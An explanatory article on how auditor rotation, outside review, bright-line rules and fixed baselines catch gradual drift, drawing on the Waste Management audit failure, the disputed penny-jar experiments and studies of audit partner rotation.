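# Auditor rotation, outside review and other fresh-eyes remedies for unnoticed drift

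## What gradual drift is and how fresh eyes are meant to catch it

A fresh-eyes remedy is a way to catch a slow decline that the people closest to it may have stopped noticing. An organisation can schedule regular replacements for the people who check its conduct, bring in an outsider, set a limit in advance, or keep a dated record of past conditions to compare with the present. Most of the evidence comes from company audits, because some governments have forced companies to change auditors, which let researchers study the accounts that followed.

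### Waste Management and its auditor

Waste Management, an American rubbish-collection company, hired the audit firm Arthur Andersen before going public in 1971 and still used it in the 1990s. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001). By 1988 members of the audit team had recognised that the company used "aggressive" accounting to lift its profits. For instance, the company repeatedly cut the year's depreciation charge on its trucks and containers in the final quarter, which made expenses look smaller. Over the next few years the team found and documented several more such practices.

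In early 1994, while finishing the 1993 audit, the auditors found $128 million of uncorrected errors, enough to reduce net income before special items by 12%. The company refused to correct them. Senior Andersen partners then compared only the errors that had arisen in 1993 with that year's profit, decided they were too small to matter, and approved the accounts while telling the company to change its practices. A year later the uncorrected errors totalled $163 million. The partners asked whether the company had "taken the pill" yet, applied the same test and approved the accounts again. In 1995 the company quietly used a one-off gain to absorb $160 million of expenses and old errors. Andersen's partners knew this broke the accounting rules but still approved that year's accounts, and they approved the 1996 accounts too.

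In 1998 Waste Management corrected its accounts, which had overstated its after-tax profit by 15% for 1992, 57% for 1993, 25% for 1994 and 78% for 1995. The profit it had reported for 1996 became a loss. In its *Complaint* against six former executives, the SEC alleged that the inflated earnings of one period became the floor for the next, so each manipulation had to be followed by another. "We've been doing this long enough that the problem has mounted," the chief accounting officer told directors in early 1997. A new chief executive, hired that summer, brought the problem into the open by ordering a review of the accounts. He left after barely four months, reportedly because he found the accounts "spooky".

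Andersen settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. If the findings are right, its auditors noticed the errors, listed them, argued about them and approved the accounts anyway. The case is therefore better evidence of how informed people can keep approving one step after another than of how they fail to notice. A similar build-up occurred at Satyam, an Indian software company. Its chairman's confession, which India's securities regulator reproduced in *Order in the matter of Satyam Computer Services Ltd*, described a "marginal gap" between real and reported profit that had grown over the years. By the end, Satyam was reporting a quarterly operating margin of 24% when the true figure was 3%.

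Drift is a change for the worse made of steps too small to alarm anyone who compares each step with the one before. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check the conduct of others, such as an auditor, an inspector or a monitoring program. An overseer who relies on a rolling comparison, which compares each state only with the last, can approve every step and miss the total change. The SEC staff's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. A reviewer who looks only at the current year's error sees $20 each time, although by the fifth year the balance sheet is wrong by $100.

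### Four ways to get fresh eyes

In auditing, scheduled replacement may apply to the engagement partner, who leads the audit and answers for it, or to the whole audit firm. Replacing only the partner may not be enough. Andersen gave Waste Management a new engagement partner in 1991, and the errors continued. Andersen had picked him partly because his manner suited the company's officers, and his senior manager had worked on the audit since at least 1988. Replacing the partner also leaves the firm's income from the client unchanged.

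An outside review leaves the overseer in place and adds the view of someone with no part in the work or the relationship. At Andersen, a second partner read the accounts and agreed to each year's opinion, but he belonged to the same firm and got much of his information from the engagement team. A reviewer from outside the firm risks less by objecting, but usually has less time to learn the business.

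With a bright line, someone sets the limit in advance, while nobody is pressing for an exception, by stating exactly what must not happen or what must follow if it does. Andersen had such a rule, which required the engagement partner to consult senior colleagues once uncorrected errors passed 8% of net income from continuing operations. He did so for 1993 and 1994, and they let the accounts through because the rule required only consultation. For 1995, the audited company's use of a one-off gain brought the errors below 8%, and the consultation with the two partners whom the rule had brought in stopped.

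With a fixed baseline, the same overseer may stay but compares each new state with a dated record of the original standard, however old that record is. Andersen and Waste Management signed something close to such a record in 1994, a list of accounting practices that the company had to correct. The auditors scored the company's progress every quarter during 1995, found little progress, and stopped scoring in 1996. Two years later, the company corrected its accounts and revised every practice on the list. The record was good, but nobody with the power to act had made the accounts depend on it.

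### How an audit works

A company's managers write its financial statements, which report what it earned, owns and owes. Investors and lenders have to rely on those figures without seeing the books, so US law requires every public company to have an independent accountant examine the statements. The audit firm sends a team, led by an engagement partner, to study how the company records its business, test a selection of transactions and balances, and propose corrections for any mistakes it finds. If managers refuse a correction, the auditors must decide whether the remaining errors are material, meaning large or important enough to change a reasonable reader's judgment. If they are not, the firm issues an unqualified opinion, the ordinary clean report. If they are, it should qualify the opinion or withhold it.

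Companies pay their own auditors. James Doty, chairman of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, called this "the fundamental conflict" when the PCAOB (2011) asked the public whether to make companies change audit firms. Waste Management capped Andersen's audit fee but let the firm earn more through "special work". Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and it took those billings into account when it set the engagement partner's pay.

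After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to weaken auditors' ties to the companies they audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee, a group drawn from the company's board of directors, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It barred auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients and made the lead and reviewing partners step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. The act did not require companies to change audit firms, but Congress asked its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study that idea.

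### Two claims about tenure

Tenure is how long an overseer has watched the same client, site or system. In *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the GAO found that the thousand largest US companies had kept their audit firm for 22 years on average. About a tenth had used the same firm for more than 50 years.

Supporters of compulsory rotation argue that auditors who see the same managers every year grow comfortable with them and accept their explanations too readily, a danger known as the familiarity threat. They usually add that a firm expecting decades of fees has a financial reason to avoid disputes with its client. The two problems need different remedies, because a new partner from the same firm may be less trusting but still has the fees to protect.

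Opponents answer that tenure builds the knowledge an auditor needs to find errors. A newcomer does not know which warehouse always miscounts its stock or which subsidiary's figures deserve a second look. About 95% of the larger audit firms that the GAO surveyed said that knowing the particular client was of great or very great importance in detecting misstatements. Of the firms and companies with a view, more than 83% said that a new auditor needs two to three years or longer to become familiar with a client. About 79% thought that the risk of a failed audit is higher in the early years. The GAO collected these opinions from people who would have borne the cost and nuisance of compulsory change, and it did not count actual errors.

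Both claims can be true of the same auditor, who would then miss errors early on because they know too little and later because they are no longer suspicious enough. The practical question is when the second risk becomes greater than the first. Experiments can test parts of the mechanism, such as whether people overlook gradual change, but studying real audits requires some measure of audit quality.

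### Estimating audit quality

Audit quality is how likely an audit is to find and report material errors. Researchers use proxies for it because an outsider who sees a clean opinion cannot tell whether the accounts were sound or the auditor missed an error.

A restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published, is the plainest sign that an audit failed. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2020) checked popular proxies for audit quality against allegations of deficient auditing in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 shareholder lawsuits. Restatements consistently predicted all six of the most common allegations, though this may be partly because restatements often prompt the lawsuits. Restatements also record only the errors that someone caught, so Waste Management would have counted as well audited until its 1998 restatement. A new auditor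 who uncovers a predecessor's mistakes also causes a restatement, so a rise in restatements after a change of auditor can mean better oversight.

Unusual accruals may show up sooner. Accruals are the parts of reported profit that do not match cash received or paid in the same period, and managers have some freedom in estimating them. Researchers predict a normal level from figures such as sales growth and equipment, then treat any difference from that level as a sign of manipulation. Waste Management's habit of extending the estimated useful lives of its trucks would tend to produce such a difference. An honest company could also show one in an unusual year, because the prediction can be wrong.

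Audit adjustments are corrections that the auditor gets the company to make before it publishes its accounts. They reflect the auditor's work most directly, but companies seldom disclose them. Their number is also hard to interpret, because few adjustments may mean either accurate books or a lenient auditor.

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Researchers have often treated willingness to issue one as a sign of independence, though this measure is of little use for healthy companies. Aobdia, an accounting researcher with access to confidential inspection data, found in an early version of his study that audits with such warnings were more likely to have deficiencies, which would be consistent with auditors using the warning as a disclaimer. The published version, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit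 Quality?*, compared fifteen academic measures with the results of PCAOB inspections and audit firms' internal inspections, and found that only three were significantly associated with both.

Inspectors read the auditor's files and judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, so an audit can fall short even when the accounts are right. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit industry, counted 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022 in figures published by NACD, the US association of company directors. Inspectors found 31% deficient, while fewer than 1% led to a major restatement. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares low rates of material restatement with inspection deficiency rates as high as 46%, and concludes that audit opinions are very accurate. Restatements can't support so strong a conclusion, because they don't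 include errors that are still undiscovered.

Inspection can also change the work it measures. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that audit teams can often predict their firm's internal inspections and concentrate their effort on the audits the firm later selects.

The inspectors' standard may also drift. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years at the PCAOB, raises this possibility in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in 2025. Anthropic's AI model Claude calculated, and Kramer checked, that chance would produce such a drop about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer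 suspects that the regulator became more lenient but admits he is speculating, and the published rate alone doesn't show whether the audits improved or the inspections became less strict.

### Why companies' own choices spoil the comparison

Even with a perfect measure, comparing long tenures with short ones would be misleading, because companies and auditors choose whether to stay together. An auditor may resign from a client whose books look risky, or a company may dismiss an auditor who objects and look for a more lenient one. According to the GAO, nearly 3% of large companies usually changed auditors each year, and investors treated an unexplained change as a "red flag".

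A made-up example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 companies are troubled and have a 20% chance of a restatement, while the other 9,000 have a 2% chance. Suppose also that tenure has no effect, but that 15% of troubled companies change auditor in a given year, against 1.5% of sound ones. The 285 companies with new auditors will then have a restatement rate of about 11.5%, compared with about 3.6% for the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that new auditors roughly triple the risk of a restatement. The bias can also run the other way, if the auditors who last are the ones who never make trouble. Researchers can adjust for size, debt and other visible differences, but they have no data on managers' private reasons for keeping an auditor.

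Under compulsory rotation, companies change auditor on a set schedule, so the change isn't linked to the state of their books. Researchers can follow the same companies before and after the change and compare them with others that are not yet due to switch. Andersen's collapse in 2002 had a similar effect, because its clients had to find a new auditor whatever the state of their books. More than 80% of the large companies that changed auditor in the two years before the GAO's survey were replacing Andersen.

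Neither test is perfect. Andersen's former clients shared a discredited auditor, and the firms that took them on had good reason to be careful that year. Under a rotation law, the company still picks the next auditor, and both sides know years ahead when the current auditor's term will end. Legislators also tend to pass such laws after scandals, together with other reforms, so a study needs a comparison group of companies that faced the same reforms but were not forced to change auditors.

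## Finding out why an overseer missed the drift

Anyone choosing a fresh-eyes remedy first has to work out why the existing overseer didn't report the decline. The overseer may not have noticed it, may have noticed but had reasons to keep quiet, or may never have known enough to recognise it. All three failures end in a clean report, so they look alike from outside, but a remedy for one can make another worse. A newcomer helps if the old overseer had grown used to the client, but if nobody on the team understood the client's business, a newcomer will understand it even less.

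### Signs in the record

The overseer's files are the best place to start. An overseer who noticed the drift and kept quiet usually leaves a trail, such as a concern that someone later waived, a draft finding that someone softened in the final report, or a test of importance that someone changed after it gave an unwelcome answer. Andersen's files on Waste Management, for example, listed the errors that its auditors then let through. The remedy in that case is to give the decision to someone who loses nothing by objecting, or to set the consequences of a finding in advance. A replacement with the same employer and the same fees at stake will probably find the same errors and accept the same compromise.

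Failure to notice leaves less written evidence. The right figures are in the file and the overseer had the skill to read them, but nobody recorded a doubt. Comparisons go back only one year, and explanations shrink from a page to a line reporting no change. One check is to give the whole run of figures to an equally skilled colleague who has never worked on the client. If the colleague sees the decline at once, skill was not the problem, and either a newcomer or a fixed baseline should help.

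If an overseer missed the drift because they lacked knowledge, their work will have gaps, such as a test nobody ran, a subsidiary nobody visited or a specialist nobody consulted. The remedy is expertise, access or more time with the client. Rotation would only bring in a new auditor who has to learn about the client from scratch.

Misses early in an overseer's tenure also suggest ignorance, while later ones suggest habit. Misses caused by self-interest should be worst with the clients who matter most to the overseer's income or career. These are inferences from how each failure works, and real cases mix the causes. The overseer's own explanation is weak evidence, because it is much safer to admit missing the drift than to admit noticing it and signing off anyway.

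### The penny-jar experiments

Vision research has found that people often miss slow changes in a picture they are looking at, which gives some support to the idea that overseers overlook gradual decline. The best-known attempt to show the same effect for misconduct is *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), which reports four laboratory studies in which people approved or rejected estimates of the money in a jar of pennies.

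Study 1 had 76 participants, mostly students, split evenly between two groups. They saw a few practice jars with the true totals, made some estimates of their own, and then judged 16 estimates supplied by the experimenters. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. Every jar held about $10. In the sudden group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 and remained there. In the gradual group, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups judged the same estimates.

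Each step was about 4% of the jar's value, so an approver who relied on a rolling comparison would have seen little to object to. The total error passed the 10% limit in round 4, when the estimate was $11.21 and the jar held $10.01.

Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they passed and nothing for a rejection. The computer had a 10% chance of checking each estimate, and an approver caught passing one outside the limit lost $5. Gino and Bazerman meant this to resemble the position of an auditor, who gains by pleasing the client but faces a heavy penalty if caught. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so passing an estimate known to be false was slightly profitable.

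Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the sudden group 24%. The gap was already there in round 11, when the groups approved 26% and 3%. By round 16 the rates had risen to 61% and 37%, so the sudden group had also become more lenient. Both groups had the same pay scheme, so pay alone could not explain the difference.

A higher approval rate doesn't show that people failed to see the inflation. To test whether they had, Study 2 had 74 participants decide whether to approve estimates for 12 rounds and then make their own for four. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's $10.23. The gradual increase had apparently raised what people thought was in the jar, but only by about $1, when the estimates they reviewed had been inflated by $4. In round 12, 59% of the gradual group approved an estimate of $14, so many of them probably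 approved a figure they didn't believe. Even the $1 difference is hard to interpret. Participants earned 8% of their own estimate if it was within 10% of the truth, which rewarded guessing slightly high, and Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that the gradual group may have thought they could get away with more.

The other two studies changed the approvers' pay:

| Study | How approvers earned money | Gradual group approved | Sudden group approved |
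|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Share of each estimate passed, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| Study 3 | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| Study 3 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| Study 4 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In Study 3, which had 148 participants, removing the reward for approval lowered the gradual group's approval rate by 25 percentage points, about the same as the 24-point gap between the gradual and sudden groups under the original pay. Participants in the gradual group also decided faster, in 5.6 seconds against 7.4. They completed word fragments such as "F R _ _ _" with fewer words related to wrongdoing, such as "fraud", which Gino and Bazerman took as evidence that these participants were thinking less about ethics. Study 4, with 65 participants, rewarded accuracy and still found a gap, though approvals were much rarer.

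Oddly, the gradual group's approval rate in Study 1 jumped from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate barely moved. Studies 2 and 3 had similar jumps. Low approval in round 11 makes sense for the sudden group, which had just seen the estimate rise by $4, but the gradual group had seen only another 40-cent rise. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may become less sensitive as violations repeat, but the gradual group had already seen seven rounds of estimates outside the limit. They also reported approval rates only from round 11 on, so readers can't tell whether the gradual group hesitated when the estimates first passed 10%.

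The design is also a poor test of rotation, because none of the approvers was a newcomer. The sudden group had just seen ten honest estimates, so it had a good baseline. A new auditor who arrived in round 11 would see a $14 estimate without knowing that similar jars had recently been estimated at $10. Taken at face value, the studies support keeping a record of the original standard more than they support changing the person who applies it.

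### The failed replication

There is now good reason to doubt them. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record what they know about their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which repeated the original procedure with new participants. The replication did not confirm the original results, and Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* listing in FORRT's public database of replications also shows one failed attempt, presumably the same one, and no successful ones. Bazerman's notice gives no sample size or approval rates, so it doesn't show whether the new participants had a weaker effect or none.

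Bazerman cannot check the original data either. His entry records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

In 2023 Data Colada, a group of three researchers who investigate suspicious data, began a series of posts, starting with *Clusterfake*, that set out evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers, published in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. The penny-jar paper is not one of the four, but Data Colada said it believed that many more of Gino's papers contained fake data, "perhaps dozens". According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* in *The Atlantic*, Harvard's internal investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in the four papers. *Inside an Academic Scandal* (Bazerman, 2025) acknowledges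 that Gino maintains her innocence.

The established problem with the 2009 paper is that its result did not replicate. That isn't evidence of fabrication, since honest results also fail to replicate, and research on dishonesty seems especially prone to this. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that few of the findings would replicate. Designers of oversight systems can keep the penny-jar result as a hypothesis but shouldn't use its percentages to predict how many overseers will miss a gradual decline.

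### Other tests of the slippery slope

A study with professional auditors found no such effect. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues (2020) first tested whether Dutch financial controllers and executive MBA students became more willing to misreport earnings after breaking a minor, harmless rule. Participants were willing to misreport when the chief financial officer was kind to staff and relaxed about earnings targets, whether or not they had already broken the minor rule. In a second experiment, auditors evaluated executives' decisions under the same conditions. An earlier minor violation made no difference to the auditors' assessments, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a harsh tone.

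The auditors in the experiment failed to treat small earlier violations as a warning. They also associated fraud with an unpleasant boss, although the people in the first experiment misreported under a pleasant one. These mistakes look more like missing knowledge than inattention, and a new auditor with the same beliefs would make them too. The experiment doesn't rule out that long acquaintance dulls judgment, because its auditors had not spent years approving the same client's accounts.

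Overseers might also keep noticing a problem but gradually stop minding it. Effron and Brady, in a 2025 paper whose abstract Lewis (2025) reprinted in *Normalizing*, propose that hearing repeatedly about the same transgression dulls people's emotional response and can soften their condemnation. They studied viral news, where hearing about a transgression from several sources may have a competing effect. If an inspector's response has dulled in this way, the files might show the same fault receiving a milder grade each year. A newcomer could help, provided the inspectorate doesn't present the old grades as a guide to what is normal.

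Most other research on slippery slopes concerns the people who misbehave. Welsh and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Slippery Slope* that small transgressions lead to larger ones through moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that a standard doesn't apply to what they are doing. If they are right, an overseer who objects early may stop a small offence from growing, but we can't infer from this whether the overseer will notice the early steps.

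Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite pattern. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. Bribery may differ from padding a score, since one large bribe can be easier to justify than a long series of small ones. Still, a history free of small violations doesn't rule out a large one. An overseer can catch a sudden change by comparing with last year, as long as the evidence reaches them.

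An offender's own story of a gradual slide needs some caution, because it makes the offender sound weak, which is more sympathetic than having been dishonest from the start. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who admitted inventing data, described starting with flattering analyses, then changing an unexpected 2 into a 4, and finally making up whole experiments. "Nobody ever checked my work," he wrote. Bazerman retells this story but adds that people close to the case told him the fraud began earlier than Stapel claims, perhaps with his dissertation.

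Accounting records provide evidence that doesn't depend on confessions. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 companies that had faced SEC enforcement over their accounts. In about a quarter of them, the misstatements met the legal standard for intent from the start. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily deliberate. When results fell short of their hopes, managers had to admit it or deliberately misstate the next period's earnings, and the misstatements grew.

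An auditor who approved the first year's figures may have had no dishonesty to detect. The useful evidence comes later, when the auditor can compare managers' forecasts with what happened. An auditor who starts the comparison over every year loses that evidence, and so does a new auditor who never reads the old forecasts. But the 49 companies are all ones the SEC caught, so the proportions may not hold for misreporting in general.

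### Moral seduction

A rival explanation is that the overseer missed the drift because of their own interests. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction". Bazerman co-wrote the article, but its argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on the penny-jar data.

The argument begins with an auditor who wants to be honest but whose firm profits from keeping the client. Much of accounting calls for judgment, such as estimating how long a truck will last or how many customers won't pay. People tend to accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in evidence that doesn't, so the auditor settles one doubtful item after another in the client's favour while feeling impartial. Each approval also makes it harder to object later, because the auditor would have to explain why they accepted something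 similar last year. After several years, the auditor may have accepted much more than they would have agreed to at the start.

This account makes it harder to tell an auditor who failed to notice a problem from one who chose to stay silent. The seduced auditor really doesn't see the problem, and the files would contain no suppressed doubts, yet the fees are the underlying cause, so knowing whether the auditor was sincere won't settle which remedy to use. A better test is to compare how the same auditor treated similar questions at clients of different value to the firm. If the auditor was more lenient with clients who paid higher fees, but not with longer-standing clients, the fees are the likelier cause.

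The two explanations also differ on what should happen after a replacement. If familiarity caused the failure, a new engagement partner should see the accounts clearly, at least for a few years. If the fees caused it, a new partner at the same firm will have some advantage at first, with no past approvals to defend, but will soon face the same temptation. Waste Management's errors continued after its engagement partner changed, which fits the second explanation, though the senior manager had stayed.

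The penny-jar studies, where changing the approvers' pay had large effects, can't settle the matter. Those results come from the same paper as the slope effect, and the data behind both are missing, so a reader who distrusts the slope effect has no good reason to rely on the pay results.

### How much of the case depends on failure to notice

Partner rotation depends most on the explanation that the overseer had grown used to the company. The firm keeps its client and its income, so a new partner mainly brings a mind that hasn't adjusted to the company. A new partner also has no earlier approvals to protect, which would help even if the predecessor had noticed everything. Firm rotation has a further justification, because it ends the prospect of indefinite fees. An outside review can bring both fresh attention and freedom from the relationship, depending partly on who pays the reviewer. Bright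 lines are useful even when an overseer sees the drift clearly but is under pressure to give way.

The argument for a fixed baseline doesn't depend on psychology, so the failed replication doesn't weaken it. In the SEC staff's example of the overstated liability, even an alert reviewer would miss the total error because the procedure covers only one year's error. A new reviewer following the same procedure would miss it too, but anyone who added up the errors would see the problem.

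The stronger claim, that watching a slow decline makes a competent overseer unable to see it, has lost most of its laboratory support. It could still be true, since a failed replication with penny jars is weak evidence about ten years with the same client. Partner rotation is a fairer test than the laboratory experiments because it changes the person while leaving the firm and its fees in place.

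## Rotating the lead auditor

Under partner rotation, the lead auditor leaves but most of the team usually stays. If working with the same company for years dulls a lead auditor's judgment, audits should get worse over that person's term and improve when a replacement arrives.

### What the rules require

American and European rules differ in who must leave, how soon and for how long:

| Rule | Who must rotate | Longest term | Time away |
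|---|---|---|---|
| US, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Engagement partner | 7 years | 2 years |
| US, now | Engagement partner and review partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| US, now | Other partners with a substantial part in the audit | 7 years | 2 years |
| European Union | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |

The review partner is a second partner who checks the team's main judgments before the firm issues its opinion. In the United States, years in either role count towards the same limit, so nobody can lead an audit for five years and then switch to reviewing it. Someone who led a company's audits for 2020 to 2024 could not return until the 2030 audit. Very small audit firms, which may have no other partner to assign, are exempt if the PCAOB reviews their audits of public companies at least once every three years.

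The European rule comes from Regulation 537/2014, which covers listed companies, banks and insurers. Its "key audit partners" include those responsible for auditing the whole group and its important subsidiaries. Member states may set a shorter limit. The audit firm must also rotate the other senior people on the team gradually, though the regulation sets no timetable.

The disputed part of the American reform was the cooling-off period, the time a rotated partner must stay off the audit. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) recounts that large audit firms supported the aims of rotation but often asked the SEC for a shorter break, especially for review partners. Other commentators warned that a partner could spend a short break as the client's "relationship partner" and then take charge of the audit again. A partner who expects to return soon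 also has a reason to stay on good terms with managers, and a temporary successor has a reason not to embarrass them.

### Two ways a change of partner could help

The usual argument is that a new partner brings a "fresh look", with no earlier approvals to defend.

Rotation could also improve the predecessor's work. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to settle doubtful items beforehand. This deterrent could work even if the successor never finds anything.

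A fresh look should uncover more errors just after the change, while deterrence should make the outgoing partner stricter before it, perhaps most of all in the final year. The new partner's unfamiliarity with the client weakens both effects.

However, strictness in a partner's final year doesn't prove deterrence. A departing partner no longer needs the managers' goodwill, and may insist on a correction simply because a successor will have to deal with any continuing argument next year.

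### The study of the US regulator's records

Gipper and colleagues also carried out the largest American study of partner rotation, published in final form in 2021 as *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. American companies did not then have to name their engagement partners, so earlier researchers had used small samples or guessed when partners changed. The PCAOB gave Gipper and colleagues confidential records from its inspection programme. Two of the three researchers held posts at the PCAOB, which checked the study for confidential information but did not vet its results.

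The records covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. These clients made up about 85% of the market value of all SEC-registered companies. The sample had 3,852 partner changes, of which 2,385 were mandatory, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication.

To avoid comparing sound companies with troubled ones, Gipper and colleagues compared each company with itself at different points in its partner's term. They also allowed for changes that affected every company in a given year, and for how long the audit firm had served the client. The 2017 version used these measures of audit quality:

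- accruals, both in total and after subtracting the level predicted for a similar company
- restatements, counted once in the year of the error and again in the year of the announcement
- going-concern opinions and warnings of serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls
- two fraud scores, which estimate from the accounts how closely a company resembles known manipulators
- deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors or the audit firm's own inspectors found.

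Almost none of these changed with the partner's tenure. The estimated change in total accruals was close to zero and fairly precise. Gipper and colleagues calculated that they could have detected a change of 0.07% of total assets per year of tenure, or $700,000 a year for a company with $1 billion in assets.

In their simplest comparison, which matched companies only by industry, year and basic financial characteristics, unusual accruals had appeared to shrink as partners stayed longer, as if experience improved the audit. The pattern disappeared once the researchers also accounted for the audit firm's own rating of each client's risk, how long the firm had served the client, and more details of the client's business. An earlier study by Manry and colleagues had found such an improvement in a sample of only 90 observations. Differences between clients may explain some of those older results.

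The inspection results, which reflect the judgments of people who had read the files, were much less precise than the accruals result because each inspection programme covered only about a tenth of the audits. In a separate test, the rate of serious findings in the firms' own inspections rose by 0.8 percentage points for each year of tenure, from an average of 8.8%. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and Gipper and colleagues, who ran many tests, advised caution about it. Still, its margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.7 points a year, which would add up to nearly seven points between a partner's first year and fifth.

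### What happened to fees and hours

Rotation changed audit fees and hours, though its effect on quality was hard to find. Fees fell in a new partner's first year and then rose over the term. Total audit hours were higher in the first two years and lower after that, so the firm earned less per hour just after a change and more later in the term.

Gipper and colleagues think new partners and their staff need extra time to learn about the client, while the client uses the change to bargain over fees. The drop in fees was clear only in cities where audit firms competed strongly, which fits the bargaining explanation.

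In a smaller study, *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017), Sharma, Tanyi and Litt found instead that fees rose after rotation and that audits took longer. They had no list of partners, so they assumed that a partner changed five years after a company hired a new audit firm. That assumption is often wrong, since PCAOB records show that about 38% of partner changes came before the five-year limit. Both studies still suggest that a new partner needs extra time to learn about the client, which either the client pays for in fees or the audit firm absorbs in unpaid hours.

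Quality may look steady after a rotation only because teams work longer to catch the new partner's extra mistakes. A firm that copied the rotation rule without paying for the extra hours might see quality fall.

Outgoing lead partners cut their hours in the fourth and fifth years, most sharply in the fifth. One wouldn't expect this of partners preparing for a colleague's scrutiny, so it is some evidence against a deterrent effect, though they may simply have become quicker. At large clients, total partner time rose in the final year, probably because the successor was already "shadowing" the outgoing partner. If so, the successor brought fresh eyes to the audit before the official change, and comparing the outgoing partner's last year with the successor's first would understate their effect.

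One partner has limited influence on an audit. At the typical client, the lead partner worked 293 hours a year, about 4.5% of the audit's total. Gipper and colleagues found stronger effects when the lead and review partners left together, including more announcements of restatements in the first year. But firms don't choose the timing of joint departures at random, so some of those audits may already have had problems.

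Restatements were more common in the year before a lead partner left an engagement early. PCAOB inspectors also found more deficiencies before early departures that had no obvious explanation such as retirement or promotion. Some firms were apparently removing partners from bad audits, so researchers who count these departures together with scheduled rotations could mistake a response to poor work for an effect of rotation.

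### Finding old errors and making new ones

Companies announced more restatements in the two years after a change of partner, which was the exception to the flat results in the 2017 version. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans had reached a similar result in 2017 by identifying American partners from the names in companies' correspondence with the SEC. They took the extra announcements as evidence that new partners were taking a fresh look.

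Restatements are often announced several years after the error, so the announcement date is a poor guide to when the audit failed. When Gipper and colleagues counted restatements by the year of the original error, they found no pattern over the partner's term. Together, the two results suggest that partners were about as likely to miss an error in their fifth year as in their first, but that a new partner was more likely to uncover old ones.

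This is a real benefit, but averaging all the quality measures would hide it. The announcements don't prove that the new partner personally found the errors, because managers may choose a change of partner as a convenient time to admit a problem.

New partners may also let more errors through. In *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, Kuang and colleagues (2020) identified mandatory rotations by hand from SEC filings, compared the companies with several control groups, and found no material improvement in audit quality. Their only statistically significant evidence, which they called somewhat limited, was that accounts audited after a rotation were more likely to be restated later. The risk was greater when the audit firm had not served the client for long.

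That last detail makes sense if the errors came from ignorance of the client. A new partner can ask colleagues about the warehouse where stock counts are always wrong if the firm has a long history at the client, but if the firm arrived recently, the departing partner may take most of that knowledge away. Kuang and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Laurion and colleagues, since a new partner may be better at questioning old decisions and worse at spotting new mistakes.

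### Corrections before publication in China

The strongest evidence in favour of partner rotation comes from China, where partners also have to leave after five years. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses data on audit adjustments, which are corrections made to accounts before publication and which companies seldom disclose.

Auditors made adjustments in 66% of the years unaffected by mandatory rotation, according to *quality audit* (2018), an account of the study by the international accountancy body ACCA. The figure was 77% in the outgoing partner's final year and 75% in the incoming partner's first. Adjustments that lowered a company's profits were nearly twice as common as those that raised them, and averaged 16.2% of profit compared with 9.8%.

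Because partners rotate on a fixed timetable, strict auditing is a more likely explanation than careless bookkeeping. A company's bookkeeping has no obvious reason to get worse just as its audit partner's term ends. The increase in the first year fits the fresh-look argument. The increase in the final year is the best evidence that partners become stricter when they expect a successor, although they could also become stricter because they are leaving the relationship with the company.

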